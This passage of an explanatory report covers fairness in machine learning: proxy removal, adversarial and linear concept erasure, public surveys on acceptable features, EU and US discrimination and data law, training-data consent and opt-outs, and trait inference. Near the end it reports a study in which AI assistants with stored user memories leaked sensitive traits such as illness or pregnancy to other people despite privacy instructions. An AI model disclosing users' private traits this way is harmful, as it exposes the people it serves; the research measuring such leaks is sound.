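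Lasso is a hard test because it is designed to drop redundant features. The mortgage data may also be a poor test. If Gillis reused the simulated defaults from her earlier study, race had no effect of its own in them, so lasso would be expected to give it little weight. The German records would then be the better evidence.

Yang and Dobbie had already answered an earlier version of this objection. They suggested removing race from each input before the machine-learning model receives it, for example by subtracting the average for the person's racial group. They did not test this, and it would change the method considerably. In the New York data, white men averaged 1.09 prior misdemeanor convictions and Black men 2.29. A white man with two would count as 0.91 above his group's average, and a Black man with two as 0.29 below his. The model's operators would need to know every defendant's race,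 and identical records would lead to different scores, which the original method was meant to prevent. Training on white people alone is a better answer to Gillis, because the model then has no race variable to drop.

### Removing an attribute from a learned representation

A neural network converts its inputs into lists of numbers, called representations, and bases its prediction on them. In images and text, no single input corresponds to a fact about the person, so developers can try to remove the protected attribute from the representations instead.

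An early method comes from *Learning Fair Representations* (2013) by Zemel, Wu and colleagues. Their model describes each person by degrees of membership in a set of prototypes, which are typical points in the data. It is trained to keep as much of the original information as possible, to predict the label, and to give both groups the same average membership in each prototype. The prediction is a weighted sum of memberships, so equal average memberships produce equal average scores, but training usually achieves this equality only approximately. Equal average scores also do not ensure equal approval rates once a bank applies a threshold, and a different model might still tell the groups apart from the way memberships combine.

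Adversarial training uses a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the protected attribute from the first network's representation. The first network learns to minimize

(error on the task) − λ · (adversary's error),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on defeating the adversary. If no adversary of any kind could do better than guessing, the representation would contain no information about the attribute, and neither would any decision based on it. But the developer only learns that one particular adversary failed. Elazar and Goldberg showed how much this matters in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained networks on tweets until the adversary could only guess at the authors' demographic traits. A new classifier, trained afterward on the finished representations, still predicted those traits substantially better than chance.

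Linear concept erasure comes with a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only linear models. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced the best-known form, least-squares concept erasure, in *LEACE* (2023). They prove that linear models trained by standard methods, such as logistic regression, can learn nothing about people's groups from a representation if and only if every group has the same average representation. LEACE calculates the smallest change that makes the averages equal. The developer needs to know people's groups to calculate the change, but not to apply it to new people.

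The proof does not cover models that combine features in nonlinear ways. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. For members of group A, both are 1 or both are −1, with equal probability. For members of group B, one is 1 and the other is −1, with either order equally likely. Each number averages zero in both groups, so LEACE would change nothing and logistic regression would learn nothing about group membership. But their product is always 1 for A and −1 for B, and a network with further layers after the erasure can learn to compute it. Linear edits can still be useful if a network mostly uses an attribute in a linear way, and researchers have tried them inside language models that screen job applicants.

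### Equal outcomes can require more information about the group

Developers can also train a network to give favorable predictions to each group at the same rate, without constraining its internal representation. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) that such networks often achieved equal rates by encoding more information about race or gender. The more strongly the training enforced equal rates, the more accurately the researchers could recover the attribute from the networks' internal state.

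This makes sense if the groups differ in the features that predict the label. To equalize the rates, the network has to raise one group's scores relative to the other's. If it isn't given the group as an input, it has to infer the group from proxies in the remaining data, so proxies help correct the gap as well as create it.

As with the x-ray models, finding an attribute inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. Lohaus and colleagues therefore built a network with two outputs, one for the task and one that explicitly predicted the protected attribute. They combined the two, in effect correcting the task score according to the predicted group. The combined network's decisions closely matched those of networks trained for equal outcomes in the usual way. They conclude that the usual methods also treat people differently by race or gender, and that US law would probably forbid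 these methods in many settings.

If they are right, a bank cannot assume that a network ignores sex just because it approves men and women at equal rates. This matters to anyone who objects to using sex in the decision, even when the outcomes are equal.

### Removing an attribute requires data on it

Most of these methods need data on the protected attribute to remove its influence. Even dropping correlated inputs requires measuring how strongly each input correlates with the attribute. The exception is a list of approved inputs, which people can draw up from their own judgment, though checking the list would still require data on the attribute.

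This is a practical problem for US lenders, which generally may not ask for applicants' race, although mortgage lenders report it under a disclosure law. A lender could estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates would leave some of the proxy effect in place. Suppose the bank with two postcodes recorded the wrong group for a random fifth of its applicants. Training with this column would reduce the postcode's weight from 0.18 to 0.13, whereas accurate data would reduce it to zero.

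The developer does not need the attribute for every decision, though. With the same-value method or LEACE, the developer could use data from volunteers who disclose their race, and then run the finished model without asking anyone else for theirs. The volunteers would have to resemble the applicants, or the estimate of g would be wrong for those applicants.

Gillis concludes from her mortgage study that regulators should test outcomes instead of scrutinizing inputs. A regulator would run a lender's pricing model on a common set of hypothetical borrowers and check, for instance, whether similar borrowers of different races got different prices. The regulator's test data would have to include race even if the lender's model left it out. She points out that the European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI law explicitly allowed developers to use protected characteristics to detect and correct bias.

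## Which features do people and laws forbid, and why?

Testing outcomes, as Gillis recommends, makes sense for people who object to using a feature because of the results. Other people think that some facts should not count against a person even if using them leads to better decisions.

### The case for ignoring accurate data

Suppose a risk tool correctly finds that defendants whose fathers were arrested are more likely to commit crimes. If a judge keeps a man in jail because of this finding, the man loses his freedom over something that another person did and that he could not prevent. He can object to this even if the statistics are right, so making the tool more accurate does not answer his complaint.

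Similarly, US judges generally exclude evidence that police found in an illegal search, even if it is reliable and would help convict a guilty person. Defenders of the rule think it is worth keeping even though it lets some guilty people go free.

A rule about inputs also protects each person individually. A defendant can ask whether the court used his father's criminal record. A gap in error rates between groups appears only across many cases, and closing it may not help him.

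Proxies weaken this argument less than they weaken the instrumental one. If the tool may not use the father's arrest and gives a little more weight to the neighborhood instead, the court has still not treated the arrest as a reason to jail the son. That defense is much less convincing if the remaining features reveal the arrest almost perfectly and the court knows it.

Somebody also has to decide which facts are off limits. Grgić-Hlača and her coauthors proposed asking the public.

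### Choosing features by survey

In a 2016 study of process fairness, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about nine facts concerning defendants in Florida. Courts had assessed these defendants with Compas, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of another crime. The workers judged whether using each fact to estimate that risk was fair. They then judged each fact again under two assumptions: that it made the estimate more accurate, and that it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high risk score.

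| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair if it raises Black people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offenses | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

When people supposed that using a feature would make the estimate more accurate, the share who accepted race doubled, and a majority accepted gender. But 58 percent still rejected race, so roughly that share of the sample objected to it on purely procedural grounds. Most people also accepted prior offenses even when they supposed that using them would raise Black people's scores, so they did not reject a feature they considered relevant just because it was linked to race.

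The researchers then trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine features. The most accurate one was right 68.1 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the workers accepted all its features. A model that used only the number of prior offenses was right 63.0 percent of the time, and 95 percent accepted it. A model with no features was right 55.6 percent of the time. Choosing the most acceptable model therefore gave up about two fifths of the accuracy that the data could add. This choice did not make the errors more unequal, since that model had similar error rates for white and nonwhite defendants.

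Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned this into a method for choosing features. The designer picks the feature set S that will

maximize accuracy(S), subject to 1 − fairness(S) ≤ t,

where fairness(S) is the share of people who accept every feature in S, and t is the largest share of people whose objections the designer will tolerate. The researchers applied it to the Compas data and to New York police stops, with 200 people judging each dataset. The police data had 30 features and therefore more than a billion possible combinations. A shortcut makes the search practical. Adding a feature loses only the people who had accepted everything so far, so each feature tends to cost less support as the set grows. Known algorithms exploit this pattern, and in the cases small enough to check, their choices were close to the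 best possible.

The same property produces some odd choices. When the researchers let the share of objectors reach 55 percent on the Compas data, the method dropped the charge and juvenile records, which most people accepted, and used age with prior offenses. Age predicts reoffending so well that the method used it even though objections to age alone nearly reached the limit. Once a model contains one very unpopular feature, adding a second barely raises the share of objectors if the same people reject both.

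The scores also depend on whom the designer asks. Of the 100 workers in the first survey, 84 were white. In the second study, very conservative people rated features as fairer than very liberal people did, and liberals' support fell more when a feature increased the gap between groups.

### Why people reject a feature

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) looked for the reasons behind these judgments by surveying 576 people. They asked whether courts could fairly use answers to ten kinds of question from the Compas questionnaire when deciding on bail. Among the 196 respondents from Mechanical Turk, 95 percent thought it fair to use the current charges and 94 percent the defendant's own criminal history. Only 46 percent accepted questions about personality, 26 percent the criminal history of family and friends, and 21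 percent education and behavior at school. More than half rejected each of five kinds of question, none of which is about a protected attribute.

Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties. Five were whether it was reliable, relevant, private, under the person's control and a cause of the outcome. The other three were whether using it could start a vicious cycle, whether using it could harm protected groups, and whether membership in such a group could cause it. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74 percent of their explanations. Relevance also had the largest effect in the main survey, where each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgment by 2.47. Someone with an even chance of calling a feature fair would have a 71 percent chance after one extra point of relevance, but only 54 percent after one extra point of control. Privacy had a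 small effect, and the two properties involving protected groups had no significant effect.

A single statistical model could predict about 88 percent of the judgments from these ratings. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly share a way of reasoning and disagree about the facts, especially what causes what. They hope that better data on causes could settle some disputes.

That may be too optimistic. Rating a feature as "relevant for making this decision" is already close to a moral judgment. A person who thinks a father's arrest should not count may call it irrelevant for that reason, and no data on reoffending would change the rating. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed people's ratings of the properties, but this does not show that the ratings are purely factual.

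Later surveys on insurance have the same ambiguity. Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in insurance*, asked 999 Dutch adults about data that insurers might use to set premiums. Driving behavior recorded by a tracker in the car was one of the few kinds that people rated as fairer than neutral. They rated postal codes, gender and house numbers as unfair, although some Dutch insurers have charged more for car insurance at addresses such as 10A. How logical a practice seemed to people accounted for 84 percent of the variation in their fairness ratings, and how much they thought customers could influence the premium accounted for 54 percent. But people may have called a practice illogical because they disliked it.

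People still object to the use of some data after being told that it predicts claims. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, Kiviat told a representative US sample that various kinds of data predict insurance claims or loan defaults, and respondents still drew strong moral distinctions between the kinds of data. By contrast, the Insurance Research Council's *Public Perceptions Regarding the Fairness of Insurance Rating Factors* reports that majorities of US consumers approved each of the 19 home insurance factors it listed. The council has ties to the insurance industry, and people may approve of familiar factors more readily than web browsing history, which Kiviat included.

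In smaller studies, people wrote their own rules. In *I think this is fair* (2025), Luo, Nakao and colleagues had 26 people without AI expertise assess a credit model. The participants wanted to protect many more features than the law does, and they tolerated smaller gaps between groups than experts usually do. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), one participant's rule kept gender, foreign-worker status and having a telephone out of the model. Another participant would allow gender and age in the model as long as they did not contribute to decisions. The researchers wrote this rule as a weight of zero for each feature, which in a linear model is the same as leaving both out. The participant may have wanted something closer to Pope and Sydnor's same-value method, which also removes proxy effects.

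### Four kinds of legal ban

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex, marital status and some other characteristics, even if these predict default. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank whose divorced customers default more often. A changed surname and the number of joint bank accounts also predict default, but only because they reveal a divorce. The official commentary on the law lets lenders ask for credit information that indirectly discloses marital status. Fagan thinks the bank could use this information unless it meant to exclude divorced people or broke the separate rules on disparate impact.

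He would close this gap by requiring the lender, when two models predict default equally well, to use the one whose features together reveal less about the protected trait. If the less revealing model predicts slightly worse, lawmakers could cap how much a model may reveal. The current ban seems to do harm, since women overpaid at the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited.

The European Union bans insurance prices based on sex, even when the statistics behind them are accurate. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women but let countries exempt insurers that had reliable data showing that sex affected risk. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, challenged the exemption, and in March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 21, 2012. The Court held that an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment,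 without considering whether the statistics were accurate.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers keep factors that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if more men drive such cars, but it may not use a driver's height or weight as a stand-in for sex. This distinction is close to Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy. Because insurers may still use correlated risk factors, the ban can equalize prices for men and women with the same car and driving record while average prices for the two groups still differ.

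Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Deleting a column labeled "race" would not satisfy this rule, because it forbids the inference itself. The Act also bans predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. This roughly matches the Compas survey, in which people accepted the use of a defendant's record and were divided over personality. But the word "solely" means a tool could still use personality alongside other evidence.

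The RealPage settlement restricts data because of where they come from. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Justice Department alleged that it let competing landlords coordinate prices by pooling their private data. Under the settlement, announced in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when recommending rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and older data reveal less about what a competitor charges now. The models also may not estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state. However, advertised rents remain available and are an obvious proxy for the private ones.

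The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that anticompetitive pricing cost renters in buildings with such software about $70 a month on average. The estimate does not show how much of that harm the settlement will prevent.

### Auditors need the forbidden data

Auditors need data on the protected attribute to check a model directly, but European data protection law often prevents them from using such data. It prohibits processing data that reveal ethnicity, religion, health and a few other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an insurer can compare men's and women's premiums more easily than those of ethnic groups.

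Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses, as US auditors do, does not avoid the problem. In *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, Papageorgiou (2024) argues that the estimates count as sensitive data even when they are wrong. The names and addresses may also count under the European Court's broad reading, since they can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Some scholars want a narrower definition because this reading could make almost any data sensitive. But most of the narrower definitions would probably still cover names and addresses that auditors use to infer ethnicity.

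Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception as part of its "digital omnibus," a package meant to simplify EU rules. Data protection authorities warned in January 2026 that simplification must not weaken people's rights. According to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI*, negotiators then restored the strict necessity standard.

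The final regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. Its new Article 4a extends the exception to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions for high-risk systems. A company may use the exception only if synthetic or anonymized data would be inadequate, and it must limit reuse of the personal data, secure them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects the people in the dataset, but a company that retrains its model later may have to collect the same information again to check the new version.

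As of December 2026, European companies may use sensitive data to look for bias, but the AI Act does not yet require most of them to do so. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine data for bias, to 2027 and 2028. The bans on biometric inference and crime prediction already apply. Two more bans took effect on December 2, but they cover sexual material that AI generates, not the data a system may use. Ceccon and colleagues point out that even once companies must examine their data for bias, the law will not define how they should do it.

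US policy has moved away from checking outcomes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allowed. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organizations that receive federal money.

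An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote that test into employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court accepted the test for housing in 2015. Borrowers are in a weaker position because the credit statute does not mention effects, and the test came from the agency's rules. The ban on disparate treatment remains in force for employment, housing and credit. But without the test for effects, US credit law comes close to fairness through unawareness, and Fagan's bank would have little reason to look for a model that reveals less about divorce.

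### Is correcting for a group discrimination?

Measuring a racial gap is easier to defend than using race to close it. If a college admits one of two applicants with the same record because of race, it treats the other worse because of race, whichever group benefits. The rejected applicant did not cause the injustice the college wants to repair. The principle that a defendant should not be judged by his father's record seems to apply to this applicant too. In its 2023 ruling on admissions, the Supreme Court said that universities may not do indirectly what they may not do directly, so proxies chosen for their racial effect may also be unlawful.

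Many people share this objection. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described hiring and bail algorithms to 1,193 US residents. Some read about an algorithm that treated similar people equally, some about one that favored historically marginalized groups, and some about one that favored privileged groups. Equal treatment was popular across the political spectrum. In hiring, liberals rated favoring marginalized groups about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it about as low as favoring privileged groups. For bail, white and nonwhite respondents differed more clearly than liberals and conservatives did. Telling people about past discrimination did not change their views.

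The algorithm in the survey preferred one of two similarly qualified people, so the results may not apply to corrections that repair an error. For example, a lender that learns its scores overstate women's risk also has to consider sex to correct them, but it is fixing an error rather than favoring one of two similar applicants.

Some legal scholars accept that such corrections are discrimination and defend them as affirmative action, which must meet a demanding legal standard. Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many corrections are not discrimination and need no special justification, because they remove an unfair obstacle without preferring anyone. Kim compares them to steps that US law already allows employers to take, such as collecting data on applicants' race and recruiting more widely to attract a more diverse group.

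She also denies that the uncorrected model is a neutral starting point, because its designers could have built an equally accurate model that favored different people (model multiplicity). So a white applicant who does worse under the corrected model has not lost something that was already theirs.

This reply works best when the models are about equally accurate, as many were in Höltgen and Oliver's experiments. It is weaker when a correction makes predictions noticeably worse, because the applicant can then point to a better model that the designers rejected for racial reasons. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outscored Black candidates. Those firefighters had already taken the exam, whereas applicants seldom have a claim to a model that a bank has not yet adopted. But the case shows that US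 courts may treat even a change of test as discrimination if race was the reason.

Kim defends only some corrections. By her reasoning, the hospital researchers who changed the label from cost to illness did not discriminate, because they redefined the problem and applied the same model to everyone. Separate admission cutoffs for Black and white students are much harder to defend. A model that receives a person's race when it makes a prediction, as the more accurate lending model did, falls between these two cases. Kim considers the law on such models uncertain but thinks some of them should be legal.

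## Can consent limit what an AI knows about a person?

Consent-bounded use lets each person decide whether an AI may use their data, whereas a ban on using race in lending applies to every lender and borrower. One patient may let a hospital use her records to train a diagnostic model, while another refuses.

### Purpose and consent in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires an organization to state why it is collecting personal data and forbids it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. For example, a clinic that records test results to treat patients can't pass them to a company that trains advertising models.

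Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. It must be informed and specific, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. But withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful, so it is unclear what a company owes someone whose data it has already used to train a model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data.

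AI companies often rely not on consent but on another legal ground, "legitimate interest," which doesn't require them to ask anyone. In May 2025 Meta began training on public posts by adults in the EU unless they filled in a form to object. A consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop this, and the court refused. Such a system treats people who never hear of the form as willing. An objection also covers only a person's own posts, not what friends write about them.

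Copyright law also has opt-outs. EU law lets companies copy public web pages for data mining unless the rights holder objects in a machine-readable form. The usual form is robots.txt, a small file on a website that names crawlers (programs that download pages) and lists the pages each should not download. A newspaper can use two lines of text to tell OpenAI's crawler not to download its pages, while still allowing a search engine's crawler. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection of mostly Dutch training text, notes that robots.txt is not the only valid way to object.

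A website's robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. It also expresses the wishes of whoever runs the website, so the people a newspaper writes about have no say in what the newspaper's file allows.

### A wrong that leaves no trace

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a million private diaries that it copied from a badly secured server. The chatbot gives good advice and never repeats a line from any diary. Most of the diarists would still object, because the company made a decision that belonged to them. Letting people make that decision is a procedural value, so a system that stays within their permissions is aligned with it even if it gives exactly the same answers as one that doesn't.

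Developers may underestimate how many people hold this value. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey in which 31 percent of AI practitioners and 4 percent of the public favored letting developers use copyrighted material without consent. The question concerned copyright rather than personal data, but the result suggests that developers should not rely on their own intuitions about permission.

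One page among trillions of words changes a model too little for anyone to detect. The page's author still has grounds to complain if the company used it without consent, because the company would have lost almost nothing by respecting the author's refusal. The loss becomes noticeable only when many people refuse.

### What permitted text costs

In mid-2023, website owners began in large numbers to refuse the use of their text for AI training. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked the rules of the websites behind three large collections of training text. By April 2024, robots.txt files ruled out 5 to 7 percent of the text. In one of the collections, C4, they ruled out more than a quarter of the text from the most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of all the text in C4.

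Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a model loses when its developer respects these refusals. They took a collection of educational web pages and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, including pages collected before the site had objected. This removed 8 percent of the text. They then trained one model on the full collection and one on the filtered version. Each had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and was trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

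The filtered model averaged 42.8 percent on ten general tests, and the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 percent. The filtered model's lead comes from one test, and it was 0.3 points behind on the other nine. Both differences are negligible. Removing another 1,158 news publishers left the average at 42.6 percent.

Both models read the same amount of text, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular pages, not of having less text. Specialist knowledge declined more. When Fan and colleagues restored the blocked medical sites late in a longer training run, the score on questions about medical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent.

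Some of the refused text also got into the data through other sites. The share of documents that contained a long passage matching a New York Times article fell only from 0.35 to 0.27 percent, largely because other websites had republished the articles. This simple kind of leakage occurs because a publisher can't block copies of its pages on other sites.

A stricter rule is to use only text that has no copyright or whose owner has explicitly given everyone permission to reuse it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court rulings and computer code. They trained two models on it, called Comma, and compared them with similarly sized models trained on unlicensed text.

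| Model | Tokens read in training | Average on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| Comma 7B | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| Comma 7B | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

For the same amount of training, permitted text produced models about as good as those trained on unlicensed text. Comma was much better than Llama 1 at writing code, but it scored 63 percent to Llama 1's 76 percent on a test of common sense about everyday activities. That test favors models trained on personal blogs and hobby sites, which are scarce in Comma's training data, the Common Pile.

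The main drawback is having less data. After filtering, the Common Pile contains roughly 460 billion distinct tokens, so even the shorter training run had to repeat many sources six times. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, about 30 times as many. The shortage affects small models less. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile did better than other open models of its size.

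The Swiss project Apertus gets far more text by using any text unless someone has refused permission. It applies today's crawler blocks to web pages collected in earlier years (*Apertus*, 2025). The first Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new 8-billion-parameter model scores 70.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scores 72.4 percent and the newer Qwen3.5 9B scores 83.7, though the Apertus model is better than both at following precise instructions. The 70-billion-parameter version scores 76.5 percent, compared with 87.6 for Llama 3.3 70B.

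These gaps don't measure how much respecting opt-outs weakens a model, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, the Swiss team gave the larger model only half of its planned additional training, to free computers for its next project.

How much text a developer loses depends heavily on how it treats sites whose preferences are unknown. For one collection of illustrated web pages, Xu and colleagues found that excluding the sites known to have opted out would remove about 2 percent. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files they had on record would remove about 96 percent.

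A model can also learn from refused text indirectly, through other AI systems. If one model learned from books without permission, it can pass some of what it learned to a second model that trains on its answers. Kandpal and colleagues therefore excluded AI-generated text. Apertus 1.5's developers did not, and they also used Qwen models to judge its answers. *Multi-SFT* (2026) warns that many datasets with permissive licenses contain text from proprietary models such as GPT-4. It provides 502,818 training examples without such text, and models trained on them usually beat the model developers' own chat versions in multilingual tests.

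### Withdrawing data from a trained model

Deleting someone's text from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the text, which can cost as much as the original training. Machine unlearning edits the trained model instead, but generally cannot guarantee that the information is gone. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping each data owner's contribution separate from the start.

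FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them to process each token. The experts in such a model ordinarily learn together from all the data, but in FlexOlmo each data owner trains its own expert.

The developer first trains a public model. Each owner takes a copy, adds a new expert beside the public one, and trains only the new expert and its part of the router on private data. The rest of the copy stays frozen. Since every owner's expert learns to work with the same public model, the developer can later combine the experts without seeing anyone's data. The output of a layer is

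y = Σ softmax(rᵢ · x) Mᵢ(x),

where x represents the current token, Mᵢ is owner i's expert, and rᵢ is a list of numbers that determines how strongly the router favors that expert. The sum covers only the experts that the router chooses. If owner i withdraws, the developer deletes Mᵢ and rᵢ. In the basic version nothing else in the model has learned from that owner's data, so the removal is complete and needs no further training.

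Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers. Adding the seven experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed at anything else.

Keeping the data separate has a modest drawback. In a smaller test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

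How much retraining FlexOlmo avoids depends on who withdraws. If a newspaper leaves, the developer deletes its expert. If one Reddit user leaves, someone has to retrain the whole Reddit expert. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the trillion used for the public model. If the text is in the public model, the developer has to start again. This is still the case for most people, because the public model was trained on an ordinary web crawl.

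Sharing an expert also reveals something about the owner's data. When the researchers gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from one private dataset, it reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 percent for a model not trained on that dataset. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that the router's starting values are an average of the owner's documents in numerical form, which reveals roughly what the documents are about.

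Developers can't easily add this separation to an existing model. *EMO* (2026) reports that ordinary mixture-of-experts models break down when limited to a subset of their experts. Designing for separation may come to require fewer resources, since *FlexMoRE* (2026) describes a version of FlexOlmo with much smaller experts.

### One person's consent reveals another

Even perfect deletion removes only the data that a person supplied. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that this makes individual consent a weak protection. If a few people disclose a trait, a company can learn which ordinary facts go with it and then infer the trait for everyone else. They call this the tyranny of the minority. One of their examples is the US retailer Target, which studied the purchases of customers who had signed up for its baby registry and used the pattern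 to identify other pregnant customers.

The number of volunteers a company needs to learn a pattern depends on how complicated the pattern is, and hardly at all on the size of the population. Several thousand representative volunteers can be enough for a country of millions, so even a 99 percent refusal rate may protect almost nobody. Similarly, if some people disclose their race so that a lender can remove the influence of race on its decisions, their data would also let the lender infer the race of everyone who declined.

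Economists call such an effect on other people an externality. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues show that it can lead people to sell their data for less than the privacy is worth to them. Suppose Anna and Ben are siblings whose health risks have a correlation of 0.8. If a company learns Anna's risk exactly, its uncertainty about Ben's, measured as variance, falls by 0.8², or 64 percent. Each sibling would lose $100 if the company learned everything about them, and proportionately less if it learned only part. The company would gain $60 from knowing everything about one of them.

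If Anna keeps her data private, Ben won't sell his for less than $100. His data are worth only $98.40 to the company ($60 for what they reveal about him and $38.40 for what they reveal about her), so he doesn't sell. But if Ben expects Anna to sell, he will lose $64 whatever he does, and selling costs him only another $36, so he accepts $40. Anna reasons the same way and also accepts $40.

The company has paid $80 for information worth $120 to it. Each sibling has lost $100 of privacy and received $40, so each is $60 worse off than if neither had sold, even though nobody deceived or forced them. Low prices for personal data therefore don't show that people care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that closing a data market can sometimes make people better off, and that competition between companies may make things worse. They also propose an intermediary that would remove information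 about other people from each person's data.

The result depends on the harm being larger than the benefit. Correlations between people also mean that a study of consenting patients can help patients who took no part. The argument therefore supports making some decisions about data collectively more than it supports always collecting less.

### Personal traits in ordinary text

In an early demonstration, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used data from 58,000 volunteers to predict personal traits from the Facebook pages they had "liked." Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88 percent of the time.

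Language models don't need volunteers for each trait, because they have already learned many such patterns from general text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether models could infer eight traits, including age, income and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95 percent of the time. In the best-known example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn," an unusual traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne, which hints at the user's location. Removing explicit personal details from the comments helped only partly, because clues like this remained.

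People determined the correct answers by studying the same profiles, so the accuracy figures cover traits that a careful reader could also infer. But the model inferred them far faster and more cheaply. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even fairly simple models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

Withholding consent to training does not stop a model from inferring where someone lives. Even if a developer excluded everything that person ever wrote, the model would still learn from other people's writing where drivers make hook turns. It could then infer the person's location when somebody pastes their comment about a hook turn into a prompt.

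In the newest studies, the clues to a person's sensitive traits come from an AI assistant itself. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five current models stored memories of invented users, and some of the memories pointed to a sensitive trait such as diabetes, pregnancy or a religion. The models then answered routine messages from other people, for example about a hotel booking. A separate language model read each message and reply and tried to guess the trait. The researchers counted only cases where the task did not require the assistant to act on the trait, and subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the memories contained no sign of it.

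When told to protect the user's privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the trait, but the reader's first three guesses included it in 25 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named it in under 1 percent of cases and revealed it in 16 percent. A typical clue was a request for a small fridge to store medication. These figures somewhat overstate the risk of a single message, because a case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the trait away. The users were also invented. Still, the models revealed traits far more often than they named them, so checking the replies for forbidden words would miss most of these leaks.

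### Rules for inferences and uses

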